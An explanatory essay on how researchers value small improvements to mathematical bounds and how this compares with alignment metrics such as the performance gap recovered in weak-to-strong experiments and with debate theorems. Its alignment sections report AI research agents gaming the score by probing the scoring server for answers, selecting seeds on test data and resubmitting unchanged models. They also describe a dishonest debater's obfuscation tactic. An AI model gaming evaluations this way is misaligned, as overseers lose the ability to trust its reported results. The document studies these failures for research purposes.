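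Before May, the gap between the exponents 1 and 4/3 seemed to measure how far the upper bound still had to fall. Lowering 4/3 to 1.3, for example, would have counted as a tenth of the remaining work. The refutation showed that better constructions had to close part of the gap from below. The upper bound of n^(4/3) still holds, but the target is no longer 1, and nobody can say what percentage of the remaining distance an improvement to the upper bound covers without knowing the correct exponent.

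### Integer multiplication

The record for integer multiplication has apparently reached its target. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba reduced this to about n^1.585 in the early 1960s. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen reached n log n log log n and conjectured that the best possible order is n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved n log n in 2019.

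The fast algorithms treat the digits of each number as the coefficients of a polynomial and multiply the two polynomials by evaluating them at many points, as in the matrix proof. Evaluation is the slowest part, and they do it with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps for n inputs.

Nobody had proved that multiplication needs n log n steps. But in 2019 Afshani, Freksen, Kamma and Larsen proved that multiplication circuits need at least a constant times n log n components if a conjecture about sending data through networks is true. This conditional lower bound matched that year's algorithm, so it was reasonable to think the question was nearly settled.

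OpenAI's October 2026 release included algorithms that multiply integers in fewer than n log n steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them alongside similar algorithms for the Fourier transform. They reopened a gap that had been zero. If anyone can turn the new algorithms into equally small circuits, the conjecture about networks is also false.

The Fourier transform shows how misleading the size of such an improvement can be. Aaronson gives the October bound as N times (log N) to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion inputs, ignoring constant factors, this saves less than one part in a trillion. On 24 November OpenAI lowered the power to essentially 1/2 and proved a matching lower bound. For a billion inputs, the new power shrinks the logarithmic factor from 30 to about 5.5. The October result had barely lowered the power, but it had already shown that the power could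 be less than 1.

The best order for integer multiplication is still unknown. The matching bound doesn't settle the question because it counts operations on numbers of unlimited precision, while integer multiplication is measured in operations on single digits.

### Scores against a supposed endpoint

Each record in the table has two scores, one against the endpoint that people expected and one against what is known in December 2026. For unit distances, the baseline exponent is 2 because n points form about n²/2 pairs.

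| Problem | Record | Score against the expected endpoint | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | ω ≤ 2.371177 | 63% of the way from 3 to 2 | 84% of the way from 3 to 9/4 |
| Union-closed sets | constant 0.382709 | 77% of the way from 0 to 1/2 | unchanged if the conjecture is true |
| Unit distances | exponent 4/3 | 67% of the way from 2 to 1 | more than 67%, endpoint unknown |
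| Integer multiplication | n log n | 100% | below 100%, endpoint unknown |

Two of the scores rose and one fell only because the endpoint moved.

For matrix multiplication and unit distances, the expected endpoint was the best known lower bound. Such a bound is strong evidence for the true value only if people have effective ways to improve it and have failed, and for ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, they had hardly any. In eight-dimensional sphere packing, by contrast, the upper and lower bounds nearly matched, so the true value had to be close to the expected one.

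The union-closed sets problem is more like the first two problems. The family of all subsets shows that the constant cannot exceed 1/2, but nobody has ruled out a family in which the most common element lies in, say, 45% of the sets. *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (2026) disproves a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the sets carry weights, but this does not refute Frankl's conjecture. Liu's record is 0.117 below 1/2. If Frankl's conjecture is false, the true constant is below 1/2 and the remaining distance is smaller than that.

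## How do mathematicians decide what an improvement is worth?

According to ACM SIGACT, *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2020) won a best paper award at the 2021 Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The paper lowers the guaranteed limit on a route's length from 3/2 times the shortest possible length to about 3/2 − 10⁻³⁶ times. If the shortest route were as long as the observable universe is wide, the new limit would be lower by about a billionth of a metre. The award makes sense only if mathematicians value something other than the size of a gain.

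### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds it, so computer scientists look for fast algorithms whose routes are provably at most some factor longer. In the standard version, going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found an algorithm with a factor of 3/2 in the 1970s:

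1. Connect all the cities with the shortest possible network, which is a tree. Removing one link from the shortest tour also leaves all the cities connected, so the tree is no longer than that tour.
2. A closed route that uses every link once requires an even number of links at each city. Pair up the cities with an odd number and add a link for each pair, keeping the total length as small as possible. The shortest tour passes through these cities in some order. Going directly from each to the next gives a loop no longer than the tour, and taking every other link of the loop gives two possible pairings. The shorter one is at most half as long as the tour.
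3. Follow the combined links, skipping any city already visited. The route is at most 1 + 1/2 times the length of the shortest tour.

Karlin and colleagues kept this plan but chose the tree at random. They first allowed solutions to use fractions of links, provided that the fractions at each city add up to 2 and those leaving any smaller group of cities add up to at least 2. The shortest tour meets both conditions, so the shortest fractional solution is no longer than that tour. After a technical adjustment, they drew a tree in which each link appears with a probability almost exactly equal to its fraction.

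The improvement comes in the second step, where the added links have to connect a group of cities to the rest only if an odd number of tree links leave the group. Half of the fractional solution is always enough to meet this requirement, which gives 3/2 again. But a group with an even number needs no added link, and Karlin and colleagues proved, in more than 80 pages, that even numbers occur often enough to shorten the tour by more than 10⁻³⁶ of the shortest tour's length on average.

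That figure is what they could prove about the algorithm, which may do much better. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no case where its expected ratio exceeded 4/3. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026), in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, discuss examples where its ratio is at least 11/8, or 1.375, and see no reason to think the general analysis is tight. The 2020 theorem closed about 6 × 10⁻³⁶ of the distance from 3/2 to 4/3, but the algorithm could close as much as three quarters of it.

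The three worked at the University of Washington, whose Allen School presented the award as recognition of the first improvement on the problem in more than 40 years (*Twice as nice*, 2021). Karlin and colleagues cite a dozen papers as examples of earlier work that had not improved on 3/2. But no one had proved that 3/2 was a limit. The strongest limit they cite is that guaranteeing a factor of 123/122, or about 1.008, is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge range of other problems. Before 2020, researchers could not tell whether progress had stalled because the problem was hard or because they lacked the right tools. Any improvement, however small, was enough to show that 3/2 was not the best possible factor.

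In a special case, an even smaller gain came before a large one. In 2011 Oveis Gharan, Saberi and Singh beat 3/2 for cities on a network where distance is the number of links. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Take Road Less Traveled* puts the improvement at about 4 × 10⁻⁵² and credits it with reviving the search for better algorithms. Others soon lowered the factor to 1.461, then to 1.444, and by 2014 to 1.4, which is 60% of the way from 3/2 to 4/3. Mömke and Svensson reached 1.461 with a combinatorial algorithm, so the large gain did not come from refining the 2011 analysis. The 2011 result may still have helped by showing that the effort was worthwhile.

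### Grounds for credit

Mathematicians have no formula for credit, but the results in the preceding sections and the travelling salesman theorem suggest several grounds for it:

- A first finite bound. Zhang's bound of 70 million is the weakest in the history of H1, yet it changed what number theorists thought they could prove.
- A long-standing value passed. The travelling salesman theorem is one example, and Stadlmann's reduction from 246 to 240, the first in 12 years, is another.
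- A method that works elsewhere. Finzi, McCambridge and Song (2025), in *An interview with Professor James Maynard*, credit Maynard's 2013 work with new methods that both advanced and simplified earlier results. Karlin and colleagues likewise present several theorems about random trees and near-minimum cuts as tools for other problems.
- A threshold with consequences. Helfgott's constant of 10²⁷ was small enough for a computer check to finish the proof. For the travelling salesman, a theorem by Traub, Vygen and Zenklusen carries the improvement over to routes that need not return to their starting point.
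- An explanation of what blocks the way. Katz, Łaba and Tao raised a dimension by only 10⁻¹⁰, but they also described what a counterexample to the Kakeya conjecture would have to look like.

The exact value of a number is decisive only when a result is judged by whether it crosses a threshold. A result can qualify on several grounds at once, and the importance of the problem matters to all of them. djbinder makes this last point about AI results, contrasting the Riemann hypothesis, which motivated whole fields, with ten obscure Erdős problems that OpenAI had announced as solved in 2025.

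An improvement can also be valued because the problem is a useful test. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science gave Oveis Gharan a prize for his work on the travelling salesman problem. In *Presburger Award 2021*, the committee compares the problem to the fruit fly in biology, because it is easy to state, hard to compute and so well studied that progress on it shows how well researchers understand algorithms in general. By this reasoning, a better approximation factor matters partly because it is difficult to achieve without learning something.

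### Understanding as the aim

The geometer William Thurston proposed a more general standard in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought the right question about mathematicians' work was how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Collas (2026) quotes his answer: "What we are producing is human understanding." By this standard, a better bound is worth what people learn from its proof.

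In his 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao lists about twenty qualities, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, finding an insight and explaining a subject well, and says that no obvious ranking combines them. He also warns that a field can become ornate when people keep refining results for their own sake without a sense of direction. He thinks the best work is also part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. So a record can earn some credit for its technique alone, but it earns more if other people can build on it.

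De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which mathematicians can grasp and use. This distinction used to matter less because the two usually came together, since nobody could write a long and correct proof without understanding its main ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede regard OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow as an answer that is not yet a full solution in this sense.

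Mathematicians do not think insight alone is enough either. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used one of Thurston's theorems as an example of a major insight published with incomplete proofs. They argued that such work can obstruct a field, because other people cannot safely rely on it and get little credit for filling the gaps.

Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the main value of a solution is the insight it provides. He had tried for years to solve the sphere packing problem for which Viazovska won the Fields Medal, but he calls her solution a gain for everyone, including him, because it deepened understanding and opened new lines of work. In his experience, current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, so other people have to explain them. That work earns less credit than the original discovery,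 even when the people who do it understand the result better.

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, describes proofs as a proxy for understanding in *If math is more than proof* (2026) and proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well. A motivated explanation shows how someone could have thought of an idea. It introduces a definition only after presenting the problem it solves, and it may begin with an attractive idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson's examples include the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which took Timothy Gowers about half his working time for roughly five years. Gowers has said that his Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on such projects.

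Sanderson admits that his proposal to give credit for understanding would require more subjective judgements. How good an explanation is, unlike whether a theorem has a proof, is a matter of degree, and no program like Lean will ever certify it.

### Tao's thought experiment

In early September 2026, days after the race to improve the bound on prime gaps, Tao described on the social network Mastodon how the subject might have developed if AI companies focused on benchmarks had existed in 2005. *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026) recounts his posts.

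The alternative history begins with the 2005 method of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. Less than a month after its publication, several companies spend millions of dollars on computing and bring the bound down to the low hundreds. Progress then stops, and the companies move on to another benchmark. People regard the problem as saturated, meaning that further progress would take enormous computing power, and most mathematicians turn to other subjects. Few are willing or able to work through the AI output. Nobody writes a proper preprint, and the arguments never reach classrooms or textbooks.

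In Tao's hypothetical timeline, one of the few people still in the field extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of this material around 2010, but keeps it secret because publishing it would start another race. By 2012 this person has failed to prove the full twin prime conjecture, even with the latest AI tools, and gives up without publishing the partial results. In 2013 Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop and Maynard has chosen another research area. Tao's entry for 2026 contains only question marks.

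In this story, the bound in 2005 is better than the real bound in 2013, but mathematicians know less. The most useful part of what Maynard found was his sieve, which became a standard tool for other problems and which lecturers now teach in advanced number theory courses. The actual effort also produced techniques for enlarging the sieve and for optimising over large families of functions. Someone who knew only that H1 was at most 246 could not tell whether any of these methods existed.

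Tao connects the story to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A falling bound on H1 was a reasonable sign of growing understanding as long as people could lower it only by understanding primes better. If a company can lower it without anyone learning the argument, the bound is still a true theorem, but outsiders can infer much less from it about what mathematicians understand.

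Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, in *Position*, describe a similar loss in AI research. They borrow the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes important for another. They argue that when ideas survive only by doing well on a single benchmark, ideas that would have been useful later have nowhere to develop. Tao's concern is slightly different, because Maynard's sieve was useful for the benchmark of its time. In his story, the right idea does well on the benchmark, but people fail to recover and share it.

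Tao does not think this outcome is inevitable. According to 梦晨, he praises the solution of Erdős problem 1026 as a case where AI helped both answer a question and improve human understanding. He objects to choices such as making no attempt to understand the result, leaving out experts in the field and not submitting a paper for review. He considers the focus on benchmarks fairly harmless in 2025, when AI tools could not yet solve complete research problems by themselves, but harmful in 2026.

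Stadlmann had a first proof of her bound months before she published it and was working on a stronger result. When she heard that OpenAI was about to publish, she released what she had, saying that she could not compete with a company's computing power, as 梦晨 reports. Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions, and considers promising problems the scarce resource. Three days later, he and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration calling the push to solve problems as a benchmark harmful to mathematics and to the people who work in it. Tao (2026) introduces the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

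Thurston's essay contains an older example that doesn't involve AI. In the 1970s he proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began advising people not to enter the subject because he was leaving so little to prove. Thurston thought there were still interesting questions. He later concluded that his papers had done too little to help others learn how he thought, and he worked harder at that when he studied three-dimensional spaces.

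The least certain part of Tao's scenario is that almost nobody would digest the AI results. The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging, at least for famous problems. Mathematicians have already simplified or reused the AI proofs about primitive sets, matrix multiplication and prime gaps. But these results attracted unusual attention, and mathematicians may never examine hundreds of less famous ones as closely.

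### The case for records

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) defends AI results whose numerical gains look trivial. He discusses OpenAI's October release, which included the barely faster Fourier transform, and says that people who dwell on the lack of practical uses misunderstand mathematical progress. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. But his defence depends on somebody understanding the ideas, and he gives this as another reason to keep human understanding central. He and Tao disagree more about how much value an unexplained result already has than about what makes a result valuable.

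Records can also draw people to a problem. When OpenAI sent Will Sawin its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, he thought about it over the weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving it, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. In Tao's story a race drives people away, but Sawin improved a result that an AI company had already announced. A surprising new method may attract people even if a long series of small improvements does not.

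Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts told OpenAI a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer mathematically than the disproof, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply to other problems. The AI system used known tools, though their use on this problem was new. By contrast, Maynard told Scientific American that the problem behind Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function had needed a real new idea and that the paper seemed to provide one.

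Another reason to publish numbers is that they test methods. For example, Polymath's nearly optimal ratio for 50 shifts showed that better functions alone would achieve little with the same sieve. A general description of the sieve could not have shown this so precisely. In Tao's alternative history, this kind of information would still exist, but few people would know how to use it.

A proved number is easy to compare and, with a program like Lean, possible to check without trusting its author. This is an advantage over credit for explanations, especially when results arrive faster than referees can read them. But checking a proof by computer doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate, but at the time nobody had confirmed that the formal statements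 matched the original problems. OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

When OpenAI released its proof that H1 is at most 186, commenters on Hacker News argued over what its ten megabytes of Lean code were worth. One called the code useless because no person could build on it. Others replied that later Lean proofs can rely on the theorem, and that knowing a proof exists can help people look for a better explanation. Another compared the proof to Paolo Ruffini's 500-page argument of 1799 that no general formula solves equations of degree five. Galois's later work on that question was much shorter and became far more important because it introduced a theory that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

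Tao (2026) has suggested that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution to an open problem. Such a contest would reward what he and Thurston value most, but human judges would have to decide whether an idea was new and whether it helped people understand something. They might not know for years whether the idea worked on other problems.

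## How does a gap-closed score in alignment compare with a mathematical bound?

In AI alignment, the performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor. It is already the kind of benchmark Tao was worried about, a number that AI systems work to raise with little human involvement.

### Supervising a more capable model

Chatbot developers rely heavily on human judgement. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training steers the chatbot toward responses the reward model rates highly. This works as long as people can tell which response is better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which human reviewers could not reliably judge as safe or unsafe to run. A model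 trained on their judgements might learn to repeat their mistakes.

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, studied a version of this problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task. This model is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on new examples is the weak score.
2. Let the weak supervisor label further examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. The accuracy of this student is the weak-to-strong score.
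3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. As with prime gaps, the fraction depends on the scale, and on a logarithmic scale of error rates it would be 0.51. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0 and one as accurate as the ceiling model scores 1, though scores outside this range are possible.

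A student can outperform its supervisor because the student is the larger model and may already have learned most of what the task requires from its earlier training on text. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and they can do so even if many of them are wrong.

### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets converted into two-way choices, chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best first move, and reward modelling with data used for ChatGPT.

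| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | higher, especially for larger students |
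| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | about 10 to 20 points higher |

For language, the change was an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own confident answers, even when they contradict the labels. For chess, it was a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one. For reward modelling, the larger model was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without data on which responses people had preferred.

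None of the changes helped in every setting. The confidence term slightly hurt the smaller students, and the chain of models gave little improvement on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues presented the methods as proofs of concept. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers align chatbots, and it had the lowest scores.

### PGR as a target

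In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise the PGR. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments, sharing findings on a forum and submitting predictions to a server that returned the score. They reached 0.97, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000.

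One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong. It compares each label with the larger model's preference under several prompts and replaces the label with a probability. It then trains the student on these probabilities, uses the student's answers to revise them, and trains again.

Wen and colleagues also applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, retuning only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

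A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one with a PGR of 0.78.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor.
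- On code, agents wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them, since some models were right more often.
- Some trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test and used it to train the next generation.
- Some extracted the correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time.

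The last trick works because the server returned an exact score. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, with a weak score of 60% and a ceiling of 80%. One more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.005, so someone can change a single prediction and tell from the score whether the new answer is right.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using these tricks, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. The tricks are a clear case of Goodhart's law. Their tests on unfamiliar data did not expose the methods that exploited patterns in the datasets, because the unfamiliar data had the same patterns. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten in hundreds of hours.

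The chat task was harder to game, so Wen and colleagues chose it for the main experiment. But the agents could check their score as often as they liked, so the 0.97 was measured on data that had guided their search. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the best method works.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) uses a similar score for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score on each benchmark. The share closed by agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal). In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a simulated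 audit of all ten. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

### Proof and observation

A bound on H1 is a theorem, while a PGR is a measurement on particular models and a particular test. This makes the PGR less reliable, partly because chance affects it. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 72% by about 1.4 points. That shift changes the PGR by 0.07 if the ceiling is 20 points above the weak model's score, but by 1.4 if the ceiling is only one point above it.

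Such small gaps do occur. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on several datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, because the ceiling was only about 0.08 points above the weak score. Another was 3.42 points less accurate than its supervisor and had a PGR of −1,315.4%. Le and colleagues therefore also report the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor.

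Polymath could pick the best of many functions F without weakening its proof, because each one gives a valid bound. But the highest of many noisy gap-closed scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would typically be about 5 points above the true value.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their results, which are the best of roughly 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour. Some of their agents exploited it. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

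### New models and new data

Zhang's bound of 70 million is proven and will stay true, but a PGR describes only the models and data in one experiment. A method that scores well there may do badly elsewhere, as the agents' second-best method did on code.

Changing only the dataset can change how much a student improves on its supervisor. In one experiment by Le and colleagues, a student trained on one set of helpfulness judgements recovered 73% of the gap on that set. It was 5.8 points more accurate than its supervisor on a second set, but only 0.6 points more accurate on a third. They then developed a training method that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original model. This method gave the best overall balance between familiar and unfamiliar data, but one student trained with it was still 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

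Researchers can test whether an improvement persists, though, and some results pass such tests. Chen and colleagues checked their best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the misbehaviour in nearly all these checks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

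A gap-closed score is also weaker than a mathematical bound because its evidence covers only the settings tested, while a theorem about every whole number needs no further checks. The difference is smaller, but remains, for a method that has worked in many settings.

### Averages and worst cases

The theorem that H1 ≤ 246 guarantees that beyond any number there is another pair of primes at most 246 apart. PGR, by contrast, depends on average accuracy, so two students with 72% accuracy have the same PGR even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other fails on every question about a rare but dangerous situation. The second student is much worse for many safety purposes, so an average is a poor substitute for a bound.

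Some partial results in mathematics also allow exceptions, such as the theorem about almost all Collatz orbits. But that theorem establishes precisely how rare the exceptions are, while a test score bounds the failure rate only on questions similar to those in the test.

Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by combining benchmark scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the combined score is zero. The geometric mean therefore penalises poor performance on a whole benchmark, but it does not reveal rare failures within one.

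### What a score of 1 would mean

If H1 = 2, the twin prime conjecture is true. A PGR of 1 has no comparable consequence, which is probably the score's greatest weakness. A PGR of 1 means only that the student is as accurate on a test as the same model trained on correct labels. In the example with a ceiling of 80%, a student with a PGR of 1 would still be wrong on one question in five.

Some experiments have already reached the ceiling. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct, then trained students only on the labels the network rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, the students were statistically indistinguishable from models trained on correct labels in five of eight cases, and significantly better in one. But training the network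 requires correct labels from a related dataset, and its predictions became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

The ceiling model may also generalise badly. On unfamiliar datasets, Le and colleagues' ordinarily trained students were on average 6.37 points below the comparison ceiling, and the weak labels caused only 1.15 of those points. Perfect labels from the original dataset would have left most of the shortfall in place, so a PGR of 1 on that dataset would not have removed it.

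Burns and colleagues name two further differences between their experiments and the supervision of models more capable than people:

- Future models may be very good at predicting what humans will say, because they learn from human text. Copying a human supervisor's errors could then be easier for them than copying a small model's errors was for the students in the experiments.
- The pretraining data probably contained tasks similar to the test tasks, with human answers. Abilities beyond the human level may not appear in the data in this way, and may be harder to bring out.

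Both differences could make the measured PGR too optimistic. Burns and colleagues conclude that high benchmark scores alone will not justify trusting a method in high-stakes uses, and that researchers also need to understand when and why it works. The proportion of zeros on the critical line has a similar weakness, since even 100% would not imply the Riemann hypothesis.

### Limits and endpoints

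For prime gaps, a short inequality shows that Maynard's criterion cannot give a bound below 252 at level 1/2. PGR also has a known limit. If the larger model trains on unlimited weak labels without any correction, it should eventually learn to copy its supervisor exactly, which gives a PGR of 0. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which students at first did better than a smaller teacher, then lost their advantage as they saw more of its outputs.

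No comparable limit is known for more sophisticated methods on large language models, though theorems exist for simpler settings. For example, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a two-layer network in which the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's, the best rate that an earlier theorem allows. Without such a limit for language models, someone who sees a PGR stall at 0.5 usually can't tell whether the method has reached its limit or is badly tuned. This makes PGR a somewhat weaker measure of progress, though mathematical limits can mislead too, as the limit of 2.3725 for matrix multiplication did.

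PGR has a partial advantage over a mathematical bound only in its endpoint. For decades, researchers measured progress on matrix multiplication against an exponent of 2, but OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the true exponent is 9/4, so no algorithm can reach 2. PGR's strong ceiling is reachable, because a model with the same architecture has reached it, though it may not be the best possible result.

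Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that a weak supervisor sometimes knows answers that the ceiling model gets wrong. In their experiments, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 0.46. A student that combined the knowledge of the supervisor and the ceiling model could reach 89.2%, and using that as the endpoint lowers the PGR to 0.33. The students had already picked up some of this extra knowledge, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

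The score depends just as much on the baseline. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the accuracy of the untrained student instead of the supervisor's. In one experiment, the supervisor had an accuracy of 43.1% and the student 73.8% before training. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's accuracy to 74.7%, while training on correct labels raised it to 81.2%, so the weak labels recovered 12% of the gap. With the supervisor's accuracy as the baseline, as in PGR, the same result counts as 83%, because the student was already far more accurate than the supervisor before training.

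Researchers need correct labels to measure the strong ceiling, but people would not be able to supply them for the tasks that motivate this research. Researchers can therefore compute a PGR only on substitute tasks whose answers they already know.

### What an experiment can show quickly

When a mathematical bound stops improving, it is often unclear whether the conjecture is false or no one has found the right idea. The factor of 3/2 for the travelling salesman problem stood for more than 40 years before anyone showed that it could be improved. An experiment can show much sooner that a method does not work. Wen and colleagues chose models small enough for each training run to take less than two hours, so the agents could discard many ideas in a few days.

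The second-best method's failure on code refuted the claim that it works everywhere, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture. Low scores can also be a warning about current practice, even without a theorem about language models. Burns and colleagues took the PGR of about 10% in reward modelling, and the remaining gaps on the other tasks, as evidence that ordinary training on human judgements may work poorly for models more capable than people.

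Low gap-closed scores may be more informative than high ones. If the experiments are easier than the real problem in the two ways Burns and colleagues describe, success may not carry over to the real problem, while failure is harder to dismiss.

But an experiment can also fail because of how researchers ran it. Wen and colleagues suspect that their trial on Claude Sonnet 4 failed because they asked the model to choose between A and B without letting it reason first. Methods based on reinforcement learning also mostly failed on their small models, but the researchers think these methods might work on more capable ones.

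## Are there alignment results that have the form of a bound?

Some alignment researchers prove theorems instead of measuring scores. Most of these theorems concern debates between AI systems, but some give lower bounds on the accuracy of particular neural networks.

### Debate and the class PSPACE

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could then settle questions too hard for a person to answer alone.

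Their theorem is about an idealised debate in which the judge is a fast algorithm instead of a human. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If both debaters play perfectly, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve when its memory use is limited in the same way, even if the running time is enormous.

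For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are actually 168. She has to split 169 into a count for each half of the range, and at least one count must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. A hundred rounds are enough for a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, which nobody could check number by number.

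Debates of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, so nobody can improve the theorem by enlarging the class. Its weakness is that it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and treat it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The theorem is conditional, in the sense used for prime gaps, and later work has tried to weaken its assumptions.

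### Debaters with limited computing power

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it is prime. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Her opponent Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one, so he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

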